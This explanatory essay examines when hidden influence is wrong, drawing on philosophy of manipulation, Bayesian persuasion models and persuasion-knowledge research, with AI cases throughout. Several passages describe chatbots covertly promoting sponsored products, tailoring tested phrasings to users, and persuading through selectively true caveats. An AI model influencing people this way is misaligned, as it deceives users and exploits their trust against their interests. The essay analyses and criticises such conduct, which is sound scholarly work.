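# Hidden intent and hidden mechanisms in AI persuasion: when secret influence is wrong

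## What can be hidden when one party influences another

People influence one another by arguing, advising, flattering, advertising, threatening, or making one choice easier than the rest. Influence is hidden when the person being influenced doesn't know that someone is trying to influence them, or doesn't know who, why, or how. Philosophers have mostly studied this under the heading of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), one of the earliest sustained discussions came from medical ethics in 1986, where the worry was whether manipulation undermines a patient's consent. Similar worries appear in work on advertising, political campaigns, and governments that use psychology to steer citizens. Many of the newest cases involve software. A chatbot can recommend a product in millions of private conversations,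 and a platform can choose which posts each of its users sees.

### The basic terms

In the broadest sense, influence is anything one party does that changes what another thinks, feels or does. In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), the philosopher Michael Klenk borrows the example of a passenger warning a driver of an obstacle in the road to argue that influence is not bad in itself and that what matters is how someone exerts it. The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power about as broadly, saying that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. As Noggle (2021) points out in *Manipulation in Politics*, that definition covers both physical force and good arguments, so the main task is to distinguish between kinds of influence.

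Rational persuasion is influence by offering reasons that the other person can inspect and reject, as when a friend who has read two books explains why the shorter one is better. Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. The stock example is a robber who says "Your money or your life". Morally the two are near opposites, but Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, observe that both happen in the open. The robber's threat works only if the victim knows about it. Influence can therefore be gravely wrong even when no part of it is hidden.

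To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief. Susser and colleagues give the example of a person who wants their partner to clean the house and invents a visit from their mother. Deception does not require a lie, or even a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives examples of people who deceive by packing a bag as though for a holiday, by saying something true that implies something false, and by keeping quiet. Much hidden influence consists in leaving something out, but silence deceives only if it is meant to produce a false belief and does produce one, rather than merely leaving the other person ignorant.

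A nudge is a change to the setting in which people choose, made to influence their choice without forcing it. The usual example is putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. In *Notes on the Limits of Nudge*, the behavioural scientist Pelle Hansen defines nudges more tightly, as influence that makes use of people's biases, habits and mental limits and whose effect does not depend on removing options, changing incentives or supplying new facts and arguments. A nudge need not be benign under this definition, which covers enlarging the cakes at a buffet so that people eat more sugar as well as shrinking them so that people eat less.

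*Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (Hansen and Jespersen, 2013) reports that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea of nudging, reply to critics that the setting always influences people anyway, since something has to be at eye level. The same could be said of any ranked list, which has to begin with something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation answers with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers are bound to bump into each other, but that does not entitle Jones to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some influence is unavoidable does not excuse the influence a person chooses to exert.

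Manipulation is the hardest of these terms to define. A working definition is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually think objectionable, as when one spouse makes the other feel disproportionately guilty to get their way. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, including whether manipulation has to be hidden. Covert influence is easier to define. Susser and colleagues define it as influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of if they tried to work out what was affecting their decision. By this definition, a customer who skips the line "we earn a commission on this sale" has not been covertly influenced, because they could easily have learned of the commission by reading it.

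### Two questions that are easy to run together

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation distinguishes the identification question, which asks which influences are manipulative, from the evaluation question, which asks when and why manipulation is wrong. An answer to one limits the answers open to the other. Suppose someone defines manipulation as every influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and also holds that manipulation is always wrong. Then only rational persuasion and perhaps coercion could ever be permissible, and most of social life would be wrong.

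Few philosophers define manipulation as wrong. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, relay a good reason for this from the philosopher Allen Wood. If someone asks what is wrong with social media, "it can be manipulative" is an informative reply. If "manipulative" meant "influential in a bad way", the reply would explain very little. "Hidden" is best kept descriptive for the same reason, so that calling a chatbot's sponsor hidden leaves open whether the concealment wrongs anyone.

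Whether manipulation is wrong can be a matter of degree. An interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is has probably acted rightly on balance, but many would say it would have been better to get the answer honestly if possible. Philosophers call such an act pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is a moral reason against it, which other considerations may outweigh.

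### Four things that can be hidden

Research on nudges comes closest to an inventory of what can be hidden. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) lists what people might know about a nudge: that it exists, what it is for, why anyone is promoting that purpose, who is behind it, why they chose a nudge over some other measure, and which psychological mechanisms it triggers. Hansen calls a nudge non-transparent if the people it affects cannot work out who designed it, what the designer intended or how it works. Leaving aside the policy reasoning, which matters mainly for governments, four things can be hidden: that influence is taking place, who is behind it, what they want, and how it works. Hiding any of them creates an information asymmetry, in which one party knows something relevant that the other does not.

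A bookshop's chatbot could hide some parts of its influence on a customer and not others. Suppose a customer asks for a history of Rome and the chatbot recommends one. If nothing is hidden, the customer can see that this is a recommendation, that it comes from the shop, that the shop wants to sell the book, and that the case for it consists of the reasons on the screen, which are that the book is short and recent and covers the right period.

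It takes some work to hide only the fact of influence while disclosing its intent and mechanism. Suppose a bookshop's help page explains that its chatbot mentions titles in ordinary conversation, that the shop does this to sell them, and that it works because people warm to titles they have met before. A customer reads all this. A week later they ask about Sunday opening hours, and the reply mentions that staff will be shelving a new history of Rome. The customer knows about the shop's general practice but does not recognize this reply as an instance of it. The philosopher Luc Bovens distinguishes transparency about a type of interference from transparency about a particular token of it, and a notice on a help page provides only the first.

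Next, suppose the recommendation is labeled as a paid promotion, but the label does not name the sponsor. Readers can see the arguments and know that the sponsor wants to sell copies, but not whether the sponsor is, say, the publisher or the author's brother. In practice, the sponsor's identity seldom remains the only thing hidden, because people usually find out what a sponsor wants by finding out who paid.

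Intent is hidden when the influencer conceals its real aim or whose interest the influence serves. Suppose a bookshop recommends a book under its own name and gives reasons the customer can check. The customer assumes the shop is trying to find them something they will enjoy, but the shop wants to clear a warehouse of unsold copies. If the overstock also determines which book the shop recommends, the customer is missing part of how the recommendation works as well. The example shows hidden intent alone only if the customer asked about that book by name.

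Finally, the shop can be open about everything except its method. It openly recommends the book and makes clear that it wants the sale. But the customer cannot see that the shop's software has tried hundreds of phrasings on earlier customers, or that people with this customer's purchase history tend to buy after reading that serious readers own a copy. The customer reads that sentence without knowing why it is there or what it does to them. This is hidden mechanism, meaning that the person does not see how the influence works on them and could not easily find out.

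There is no settled answer to how hard an influence must be to detect before it counts as hidden. Michaelsen distinguishes an objective reading, where transparency depends on features of the nudge, from a subjective one, where it depends on whether people actually notice it. The two can diverge considerably. In one study he cites, 71 per cent of a student sample noticed a default (an option selected for them in advance) that counted as "non-transparent". In two others, only about a third of participants noticed one. Some ethicists take a middle position, asking whether a sufficiently attentive and well-informed observer could identify the influence. That test seems reasonable for a cafeteria, where everyone walks past the same shelves, but it is less helpful for a chatbot that words each reply for one reader, because no one else sees the reply.

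### Intent and mechanism come apart

Hidden intent and hidden mechanism most need to be distinguished, because real cases usually hide several things together and "hidden influence" can then look like one thing. Noggle puts theories of manipulation based on covert influence in a different family from those based on covert intent, and ordinary examples support this distinction.

When a reviewer secretly takes money from a publisher, readers can see how the review persuades them, because it describes the book and gives reasons to buy it. They can check each reason against the book, but they don't know whose interest the review serves. With an openly announced ranking system, the aim can be public while the mechanism stays hidden. Klenk describes the influence of YouTube's recommender system as aimed at maximising user engagement. A platform can publish that aim on its front page, and a user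 can know it without understanding why a particular sequence of videos keeps them watching.

A mechanism, unlike an intent, can be hidden without anyone concealing it, and possibly without anyone knowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out variations in content, notifications and layout and keeps whichever raises some target behaviour. It could settle on methods that people would call manipulative if a human had picked them. Whether such a system can manipulate is contested, because it has no intentions in the ordinary sense. For sorting cases, it is enough to read "what they want" as the aim of whoever runs the system or, failing that, the target the system optimises. Klenk similarly suggests that such influence is not accidental, even though nobody intends it message by message.

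Four kinds of AI and software case come up often in this debate. The first is a chatbot that promotes a product or a view. The second is an engagement-optimising feed, which orders posts by a model's prediction of what will make the user click, reply or keep watching. The third is a dark pattern, an interface design (such as a pale grey cancel button) that steers users towards choices that serve the designer and that they would probably not otherwise make. The fourth is a deepfake, an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or voice recording that appears to show a real person or event. The table shows roughly where each kind falls, though individual cases will differ.

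| Case | That influence is taking place | Who is behind it | What they want | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting chatbot | Often hidden; the pitch reads as an answer | Operator known, sponsor often not | Often hidden | Arguments visible, tailoring hidden |
| Engagement-optimising feed | Known in general, easy to forget post by post | Open | Largely open: time and attention | Hidden |
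| Dark pattern | Often unnoticed | Open | Easy to guess: a sale, a sign-up, personal data | On the screen, but easy to miss |
| Deepfake | Often hidden; the clip passes for a record | Usually hidden | Usually hidden | Hidden for as long as the clip passes as real |

### Concealment that wrongs nobody

The number of things hidden does not measure how wrong the influence is. By that count, a surprise party would be as bad as a deepfake. The friends who plan the party hide that anything is planned, who is involved, what the plan is, and how they will get the guest to arrive on time. They usually tell a few lies too, and the guest has not agreed to any of it. Even so, nobody has been wronged unless the guest is known to hate surprises.

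A magician hides only the method. The audience knows who is trying to fool them and why. Jongepier and Klenk compare opaque online influence to a magic trick, which no longer fools you in the same way once you see how it works. But the magician's audience bought tickets because they wanted to be fooled, so hiding the mechanism is not always wrong. Hiding the intent is not always wrong either, as with a surprise party.

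A tactful friend who sees that you are nervous before a speech might chat about football to calm you down. Telling you the purpose would defeat it. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen counts soothing someone's insecurities by non-rational means as manipulation, but he thinks it is harmless, a social lubricant that human relations could hardly do without. The friend's chatter works because you take it at face value, whereas a caller who hears the polite untruth "Madam is not at home" may well understand it as a euphemism, so it need not deceive anyone.

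An account can permit such cases in two ways. It can treat the concealment as pro tanto wrong but outweighed, as with the interrogator, or it can treat it as subject only to a presumption against concealment, which the circumstances cancel, leaving no wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry takes the second view of misdirection in games and emotional appeals in drama. That view also fits the magician, since nobody thinks a magician has a moral reason to find a more candid way to entertain people. It probably fits the party too. The case of the tactful friend is less clear. Some people would rather hear "you look nervous, let's talk about something else", and it would not be obviously mistaken to find a very small wrong in the friend's silence, easily outweighed by the kindness.

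## What a person loses by not knowing the influencer's rule

An information asymmetry is not wrong in itself. Magicians know things their audiences don't, and doctors know more than their patients about drugs and often about the patients' own bodies. People ask for advice because others know more than they do. But it matters a good deal what the less informed person doesn't know.

### Knowledge of the product, the user and the rule

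The most familiar asymmetry is in knowledge of the product, as when a bookseller has read a book that the customer has not. Customers expect this, and most learn what the book is like soon after buying it.

A recommender may also know more about the user than the user knows about it. In *Invisible Influence*, Susser (2019) asks what would change if the cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level rearranged itself for every person who walked in. Websites and apps do this routinely. In one of his examples, a fitness app detected that a user had walked less than usual and showed a graph of the decline next to a list of "10 Healthy Work Habits", one of which was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. The app's data showed when the user might be receptive, and the user had no comparable information about the app.

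A recommender has a rule for getting from what it knows to what it recommends. A patient who can't name a single enzyme still has a fair idea of the doctor's rule, which is to prescribe whatever is most likely to help. If the doctor in fact prescribes whichever drug earns a fee, the patient is wrong about the rule and will misread every prescription.

The rule deserves the most attention because superior knowledge of products and users can serve either the influencer or the person being influenced. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that learns which products are "glossy", meaning they look better than they are. Platforms can learn this from the experiences of similar users, according to *A model of behavioral manipulation*, an account published by the Brookings Institution. A platform could use the knowledge to steer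 people away from glossy products or towards them. In the model, AI benefits users if the gloss wears off quickly and harms them if it lasts. A larger range of products makes things worse, because the platform then has more glossy, low-quality ones to offer.

### A sponsor and a hundred readers

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much a persuader can gain from someone who knows the rule and reasons perfectly. In its example, a prosecutor chooses what to investigate and must report the result honestly to a judge. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. By designing the investigation well, the prosecutor wins a conviction 60 per cent of the time, even though the judge knows what the prosecutor is doing.

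The same arithmetic applies to a book recommendation. Suppose a book suits 30 out of every 100 readers, and no reader can tell in advance whether they are one of the 30. Reading it is worth +1 to someone it suits and −1 to someone it doesn't, and turning the recommendation down is worth 0. Readers accept if they think there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the book suits them. (At exactly 50 per cent, the possible gain and loss cancel out, and readers are assumed to accept.) Without advice, they put the chance at 30 per cent, so they refuse.

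Now a sponsor enters the example, who earns the same amount from every acceptance and can find out whom the book suits. The sponsor recommends it to all 30 readers it suits and to 3/7 of the other 70, which is another 30, so 60 readers in 100 hear a recommendation. Those who know the rule can work out that the book suits half of the 60, so each of them is 50 per cent sure and accepts. Of the 60, 30 gain 1 and 30 lose 1. The 40 who heard nothing refuse and get 0, so the average across all 100 readers is 0.

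The fraction 3/7 is the highest that works for the sponsor. If more than 30 unsuited readers heard the recommendation, most of the people hearing it would be unsuited, their confidence would fall below 50 per cent, and all of them would refuse.

An honest recommender would tell only the 30 suited readers, who would then know they were suited, for an average of +0.3. Readers who know the sponsor's rule do worse than that and only as well as they would with no recommender, so the sponsor keeps the whole value of the information. Kamenica and Gentzkow reach the same result for a firm that decides how much a free trial reveals about its product. The best trial for the firm leaves buyers only just willing to buy.

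Suppose instead that readers think the sponsor is impartial. They believe that only readers suited to the book get a recommendation, so getting one makes them 100 per cent sure that the book suits them. The sponsor then has no reason to stop at 60 readers and recommends the book to everyone. Thirty readers gain 1 and seventy lose 1, an average of −0.4 per reader.

| Situation | Recommendations per 100 readers | Confidence on hearing one | Average result |
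|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0 | – | 0 |
| Honest recommender | 30 | 100% | +0.3 |
| Sponsor whose rule readers know | 60 | 50% | 0 |
| Sponsor whom readers think impartial | 100 | 100% | −0.4 |

So these readers each lose 0.4 by not knowing the rule. The remaining gap, between 0 and +0.3, exists because their adviser is a sponsor, and knowing the rule doesn't close it. Knowing the rule protects people from ending up worse off than if they had ignored the advice, since they can always refuse it, but it doesn't get them good advice.

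Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms people in the real world, limited rationality may be the reason. The book example suggests that a false belief about the influencer's rule could also be the reason. The readers who average −0.4 reason correctly from such a belief, and a better reasoner who shared it would do no better.

### Seeing how often, but not to whom

A reader who sees one recommendation can't tell whether it came from an honest recommender or a sponsor. Someone who saw all 100 recommendations could, because an honest recommender wouldn't recommend a book to everyone if it suited only 30 of them. So a sponsor publishing how often it recommends the book might seem enough to let readers tell the difference.

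*Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) shows that this isn't always enough. Its example is a used-car dealer, with the same odds and payoffs. Of every 100 cars, 30 are good, and a buyer gains 1 from a good car and loses 1 on a bad one. The dealer promises to pass all the good cars and 30 of the bad ones. Buyers can't watch the inspections, but they can see that 60 cars in 100 pass. The dealer can instead fail all 30 good cars and pass 60 bad ones. The pass rate is the same, but every buyer who trusts a pass now loses, and the dealer still owns the good cars, which are worth more to keep. Buyers who expect this will ignore the pass mark, so the dealer's original promise is useless.

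The result depends on the dealer preferring to keep good cars. Lin and Liu show that a seller who earns the same from every sale, regardless of quality, gains nothing from such a swap, so publishing the pass rate is enough to hold the seller to the promise. The same is true of the book sponsor, who earns a flat sum per copy. But suppose the publisher paid only for sales that would not otherwise have happened, and suited readers tended to find the book by themselves. The sponsor would then do better to recommend the book to unsuited readers, and the published rate would still be 60 per cent.

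### When the sponsor can tell readers apart

So far, all readers in the example have the same threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow's method also covers people whose preferences the persuader can't see. Suppose everybody knows the sponsor's rule, but half the readers are cautious and need to be 75 per cent sure a book is good, because they lose 3 instead of 1 from a bad book.

A sponsor who can't tell cautious readers from easygoing ones has to treat them alike. If it keeps to the 3/7 rule, 60 readers in 100 hear a recommendation, all of them are 50 per cent sure the book suits them, and only the easygoing half, 30 readers, accept. It does better by recommending the book to the 30 suited readers and just 10 of the others. Since 30 of those 40 readers are suited, they are all 75 per cent sure, and all 40 accept. That is the most this sponsor can get. Any rule in between would produce fewer recommendations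 than the 3/7 rule and still persuade no cautious readers.

A sponsor who can tell easygoing readers from cautious ones uses the looser rule on the easygoing readers, 60 per cent of whom accept, and the stricter rule on the cautious readers, 40 per cent of whom accept. If the two groups are the same size, 50 per cent of all readers accept.

The extra sales leave the easygoing readers worse off. Under the strict rule, 30 in every 100 of them gained 1 and 10 lost 1, an average of +0.2. Once the sponsor can identify them, their average falls to 0. Cautious readers average 0 either way. When the sponsor couldn't tell the two groups apart, the cautious readers' high standards also protected the easygoing readers, who now lose that protection even though they know the rule.

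In this model, if users think the sponsor is impartial, knowing more about them doesn't help the sponsor, because they all accept every time. Outside the model, some people are more trusting than others, and a sponsor could use data about users to find the trusting ones.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Kamenica and Gentzkow define persuasion as anything that changes beliefs, which leaves out a good deal of influence. Their model also assumes that readers have unlimited attention. In the model, someone who hears nothing about the book concludes that it doesn't suit them, but most people never think about the recommendations they didn't get.

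The arithmetic also leaves out emotion. A sentence such as "serious readers own a copy" can sell a book by embarrassing people, without making them more confident that they will enjoy it. The payoffs are also fixed, so nothing the sponsor does can change what a reader likes. Suppose a year of recommendations gives someone a taste for the sponsor's books. The recommendations were good by the new taste but may have been poor by the old one, and the arithmetic can't determine which taste should count.

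These omissions mostly lead the example to understate the harm sponsors can do when their rule is public. A person may know exactly how a feed works and still watch for longer than they meant to. The −0.4 is therefore best read as the loss from not knowing the rule, with attention, emotion and taste held fixed.

### Discounting a message once the motive is visible

Nobody knows a real recommender's exact rule, so people rely on a rougher sense of who wants what from them. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, describe how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use that knowledge to cope with persuasion attempts. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe this knowledge as literacy in common marketing tactics combined with assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them. Persuasion knowledge therefore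 covers mechanism as well as intent.

*Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* describes the central step as a "change of meaning". A viewer may find a puppy in an advertisement charming, but once they realise that somebody put it there to charm them, they also see it as a sales technique. This need not make them hostile. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater, 2024) notes that the model predicts people will be open to a business that seems to be helping them towards their own goals, and sceptical of one that seems to put its own goals first.

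Even a rough suspicion gives a person much of the benefit of knowing the rule. Suppose a reader can't tell whether a recommender is honest or is a sponsor who would recommend the book to anyone. If the reader puts the chance of a sponsor at 20 per cent, a recommendation should leave them about 68 per cent sure that the book suits them, and they accept. At 60 per cent, they should be only 42 per cent sure, and they refuse. The decision changes when the chance of a sponsor reaches 3/7, or about 43 per cent. But a reader who refuses a sponsor's recommendation for this reason will also refuse an honest one.

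The argument against hidden intent is that it weakens people's defence against persuasion. People discount a message when they notice that somebody has a motive for persuading them. If the motive is hidden, they trust a sales pitch as much as they would impartial advice. *This is Advertising! Effects of Disclosing Television Brand Placement on Adolescents* applies this argument to products placed in television programmes, where viewers may take the brand for part of the entertainment. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) roughly halved a chatbot's effect on people's attitudes by telling them its persuasive aim and instructions.

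People mostly don't assume the worst when a seller withholds information, although economic theory suggests they would. Gurney and colleagues illustrate the theory with a seller who can't lie but can leave out a quality rating. A buyer who notices the omission might first assume the rating is average. But a seller with an above-average rating would have published it, so the buyer lowers the guess and repeats the reasoning until only the worst rating is left. If people reasoned this way, a seller would gain nothing by leaving the rating out. As evidence that they mostly don't, Gurney and colleagues cite research on films that studios released without showing them to critics first. These films earned significantly more than films of similar quality that critics had reviewed, usually without enthusiasm.

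Their own experiments suggest that conversation makes people more suspicious. They asked 1,811 participants how willing they would be to eat at a restaurant, and gave only some of them its hygiene grade. Among those who didn't get the grade, people who heard a recorded phone call in which the restaurant didn't give it were much less willing to go than people who saw a Yelp page that left it out. A pause before "I'm not prepared to share that information" made them less willing still. In a second experiment, with 905 participants, they found the same pattern when the information came from Google's voice assistant.

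This is moderately good news for people who get recommendations from chatbots, but in those conversations somebody asked for the grade and was told it wasn't available. If a chatbot never brings the subject up, its user has no occasion to ask and be told that. Knowing the motive is also only a partial defence. A customer who knows the shop wants a sale may still not recognise "serious readers own a copy" as a tactic.

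### When every statement is true

A persuader can get round this defence without saying anything false. Suppose a bookseller believes that a history of Rome is right for a customer. The bookseller knows that historians have disputed one chapter, but considers the dispute trivial and expects the customer to make too much of it. So the bookseller gives several true and relevant reasons to buy the book and leaves out the dispute.

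Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this rational manipulation, and the bookseller meets all five conditions of his definition. The persuader is trying to convince someone of a claim, believes the claim is true and justified, and knows of some true information that the other person might count against it. The persuader deliberately withholds that information for fear that it will mislead, and the other person has no compelling reason to expect this. Burying the information in the fine print so that nobody reads it counts as withholding it, but leaving it out for lack of time doesn't.

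The last condition matters because people who know that they are getting a selection can allow for it or look elsewhere, just as readers who know the sponsor's rule can. Jurors know that courts exclude certain kinds of evidence, and customers expect a salesperson to present one side. But the bookseller's customer thinks they are hearing everything relevant. Breakey says that rational manipulation fails a "sunlight test", because it can't work if the other person understands and consents to it.

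Breakey thinks that secretly withholding evidence wrongs people in three ways. They haven't agreed to it, it treats their reasoning as something to work around, and it takes over a judgement that was theirs to make. Some might object that jingles and perfume sway people too, and few of us mind. Breakey answers that a person can pause and reason despite a jingle, whereas withheld evidence corrupts the reasoning itself. Others might object that listeners are responsible for their own beliefs and could look things up. He replies that they have no reason to look if they don't know anything is missing. That is convincing for an obscure fact, but less so for one that the first page of reviews would mention.

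Breakey gives two reasons to doubt that manipulation is defensible when the customer ends up believing something true. The belief may collapse when the missing evidence turns up, and persuaders tend to overrate their own judgement. He allows that the consequences might justify the manipulation in rare emergencies.

Often it isn't clear what the person being persuaded should expect. A doctor recommending a treatment can reasonably keep to the science, but because the doctor needs the patient's informed consent, the patient might expect to hear anything that would matter to the decision. If your best friend sells cars, you might expect them to put the friendship ahead of sales technique. Breakey holds that manipulation is still possible in these cases, even if the persuader thinks their role is obvious. For example, a shop may regard its chatbot as a sales assistant while customers treat it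 more like a librarian.

Such a system can easily select what it says in this way. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), the strongest predictors of successful persuasion were caveats about the unsponsored alternatives and flat descriptions of them, and such caveats can be true. The bookseller, however, sincerely believed that the book was right for the customer. A sponsor who would recommend any book for a fee has no such belief, and so falls outside Breakey's definition. This does little to excuse the sponsor, who lacks the sincerity that was the bookseller's best defense, and Breakey says explicitly that an argument can fail to meet one of his conditions and still be wrong.

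## Whether manipulation has to be hidden

The bookseller who left out the disputed chapter and the sponsor who passed as impartial both got their way by concealing something, but people also seem to manipulate one another openly, by nagging or sulking. These open cases are a problem for what Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, calls the covertness thesis, which holds that all manipulation is hidden influence. If the thesis is true, open influence may be rude or even coercive, but it can't be manipulative.

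### Where the thesis comes from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation cites the political theorist Alan Ware for an early version of the view that manipulation must be hidden. In 1981 Ware proposed, among other conditions, that A manipulates B only if B doesn't know about or doesn't understand the ways in which A affects B's choices. Because a lack of understanding is enough, a hidden mechanism can meet this condition even when the intent is known. For example, a customer may know that a shop is trying to sell them a book but have no idea how its software chose the sales pitch.

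In 2005 the philosopher Alan Strudler claimed instead that changing a person's behaviour counts as manipulation if it happens through a chain of events that works only because the person is unaware of it. He didn't say that all manipulation is like this, so an open guilt trip isn't a counterexample. His condition also requires more than ignorance. A customer may never notice the lighting in a shop, but if it works just as well on customers who do, it doesn't depend on their ignorance. A surprise party does depend on the guest's ignorance, so it is manipulation by Strudler's condition, though of a kind that few people mind.

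The fullest defence of the thesis that manipulation has to be hidden is in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World* (2019), a longer companion to their article on technology and autonomy. It starts by distinguishing manipulation from other kinds of influence. Suppose the manager of a car dealership wants her staff to work late in summer. She can argue that they would earn more commission because shoppers stay out later on long evenings, offer them overtime pay, or threaten to fire anyone who goes home. Only the threat leaves the staff without an acceptable alternative, but in all three cases they know what she is doing, take it into account when they decide, and can later explain correctly why they stayed late.

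Susser and colleagues say that a coerced person feels used, whereas a manipulated person feels played. In their view, manipulation is distinctive because the manipulator takes over part of the authorship of the person's decision. They argue that only hidden influence can do this, because people who notice that someone is trying to steer them can weigh that fact along with everything else, and whatever they then decide is their own decision. They conclude that manipulation has to be hidden.

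Susser and colleagues use a pair of cases to support the premise that manipulation has to be hidden. In both, you love martinis but shouldn't drink. In the first, your friends want drinking company and keep showing you fine martinis until you give in. In the second, your friends have heard that you plan to spend the evening drinking, and they know you worry about your weight. They post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you stay sober. On Susser and colleagues' view, only the friends who posted the articles manipulated you, even though they got you to do what you agreed you ought to do. The friends with the martinis tempted you openly, so you could recognize the temptation and struggle with it.

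On this view, manipulation need not make anyone's decision worse or create a false belief. The articles about calories may be accurate. Someone losing an argument with their partner can casually mention last week's quarrel, knowing that the partner still feels guilty about it. Minnesota truthfully told residents that 90 per cent of Minnesotans pay their taxes. Susser and colleagues think this may have been manipulative, depending on whether the state hid its purpose. Each of these cases works on a weakness in how people make decisions, such as a worry about weight, guilt, or the wish to do what others do.

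Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who helped introduce nudges, objects that "hidden" is too hard to specify to be useful in a definition of manipulation. He asks whether a government that puts graphic pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, because smokers can guess why the pictures are there and roughly how they work. On their view, people depend on reliable assumptions like these, and influence is hidden when it violates them. If people learned that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the warnings, hoping that smokers would take up drinking, they would rightly feel manipulated, even though the pictures would be the same.

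This reply is sensible, but it leaves open what "roughly" means. A customer may assume that a shop's chatbot uses ordinary sales talk, when its software has tested hundreds of phrasings on people like them. The customer then has a rough but badly outdated idea of how the influence works.

### Why digital technology suits hidden influence

Anyone who wants to exploit people's weaknesses in secret has to know those weaknesses, be able to act on them, and go unnoticed. Susser and colleagues argue that digital technology helps with all three. Surveillance supplies the knowledge, since people reveal their interests and moods by what they post, how long they look at a page, and where they carry their phones. Companies can also collect data on people through their friends. After a few hundred thousand Facebook users took a personality quiz, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained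 data on tens of millions of people through the quiz-takers' friend lists.

Platforms then make the knowledge usable, because they can adapt to each visitor and send a message at the hour when that person usually gives in. They also compare each user with millions of others, so they may find weaknesses the user doesn't know about.

Lastly, people tend not to notice the technology itself. Susser and colleagues compare it to eyeglasses, which people look through and forget, rather than to a magnifying glass, which they pick up for a purpose. From these points and the number of people that platforms reach, which for Facebook was already more than two billion a month in 2019, they conclude that people have become easier to manipulate. They think there is reason to believe that people are also manipulated more.

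The argument supports the claim about ease better than the claim about frequency. In the case Susser and colleagues regard as clearest, a newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about identifying when teenagers as young as 14 felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure", and aiming advertisements at them in those moments. Facebook denied offering any such targeting. The comparison with eyeglasses also establishes less than the argument needs. Susser and colleagues define influence as covert if people couldn't easily become aware of it, but people may easily notice something they usually overlook once they look for it.

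Their judgments about Uber show how much the thesis excludes. They think Uber manipulated its drivers with maps that mixed current demand with predicted demand, but not by lining up the next ride before the current one had ended, because drivers could see what was happening. They also don't count it as manipulation when Uber told a driver trying to log off that they were $10 short of earning $330. They accept that this message exploits people's preoccupation with goals, even meaningless ones, but it does so openly. They would worry if Uber secretly set the target to match the driver's unpaid bills. Many drivers would probably call the message manipulative as it stands.

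### Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure

The best-known counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden comes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York City, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he keeps telling her how frightened he and her mother will be if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should feel that way. She cancels the trip. Janice almost certainly noticed that her father was pressuring her. A parent whose teenager keeps asking for a new phone would almost certainly notice the pressure too, as would an adolescent whose friends keep telling them to have a cigarette.

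In some cases, manipulation seems to happen in the open. The philosopher Moti Gorin describes two colleagues competing for a promotion, one of them a recovering alcoholic. The other wants her to relapse and doesn't hide it. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness. In a digital example from Klenk, Zaire works in online marketing and knows exactly how targeted advertising works. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

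Joel Rudinow, one of the first philosophers to analyse manipulation, describes a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him and takes him to hospital. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules require her to admit him at the officer's request. She knows who is influencing her, what he wants and how he is getting it, yet he still seems to have manipulated her. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden could reply that he manipulated her situation rather than her, but Susser and colleagues, who hold that view, think the two are hard to separate.

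Susser and colleagues suspect that people who seem to manipulate openly are usually trying to hide it and failing. That fits some guilt trips, since Mike may have hoped Janice would see only a worried father. But it doesn't fit nagging. The teenager has no strategy to hide, and asking for the phone a fortieth time works because the parent notices.

They also argue that if Janice couldn't resist the influence, her father coerced her, and if she could have resisted but didn't, she was moved by bad reasons, as anyone might be. This assumes that there is nothing in between, and many philosophers think there is. In their 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course and could refuse, but finds it awkward to say no. Faden and her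 co-authors call this manipulation. The claim about coercion is doubtful too. Susser and colleagues describe coercion as removing every acceptable alternative, and a tray of martinis, however tempting, doesn't do that.

Still, the dilemma helps explain why the covertness thesis appeals to people. Klenk points out that if the target sees the influence and goes along willingly, it is hard to say what was wrong with it, and if the target goes along unwillingly, the influence starts to look like coercion. Secrecy distinguishes manipulation from both cases. Anyone who gives up the thesis has to find another way to make that distinction.

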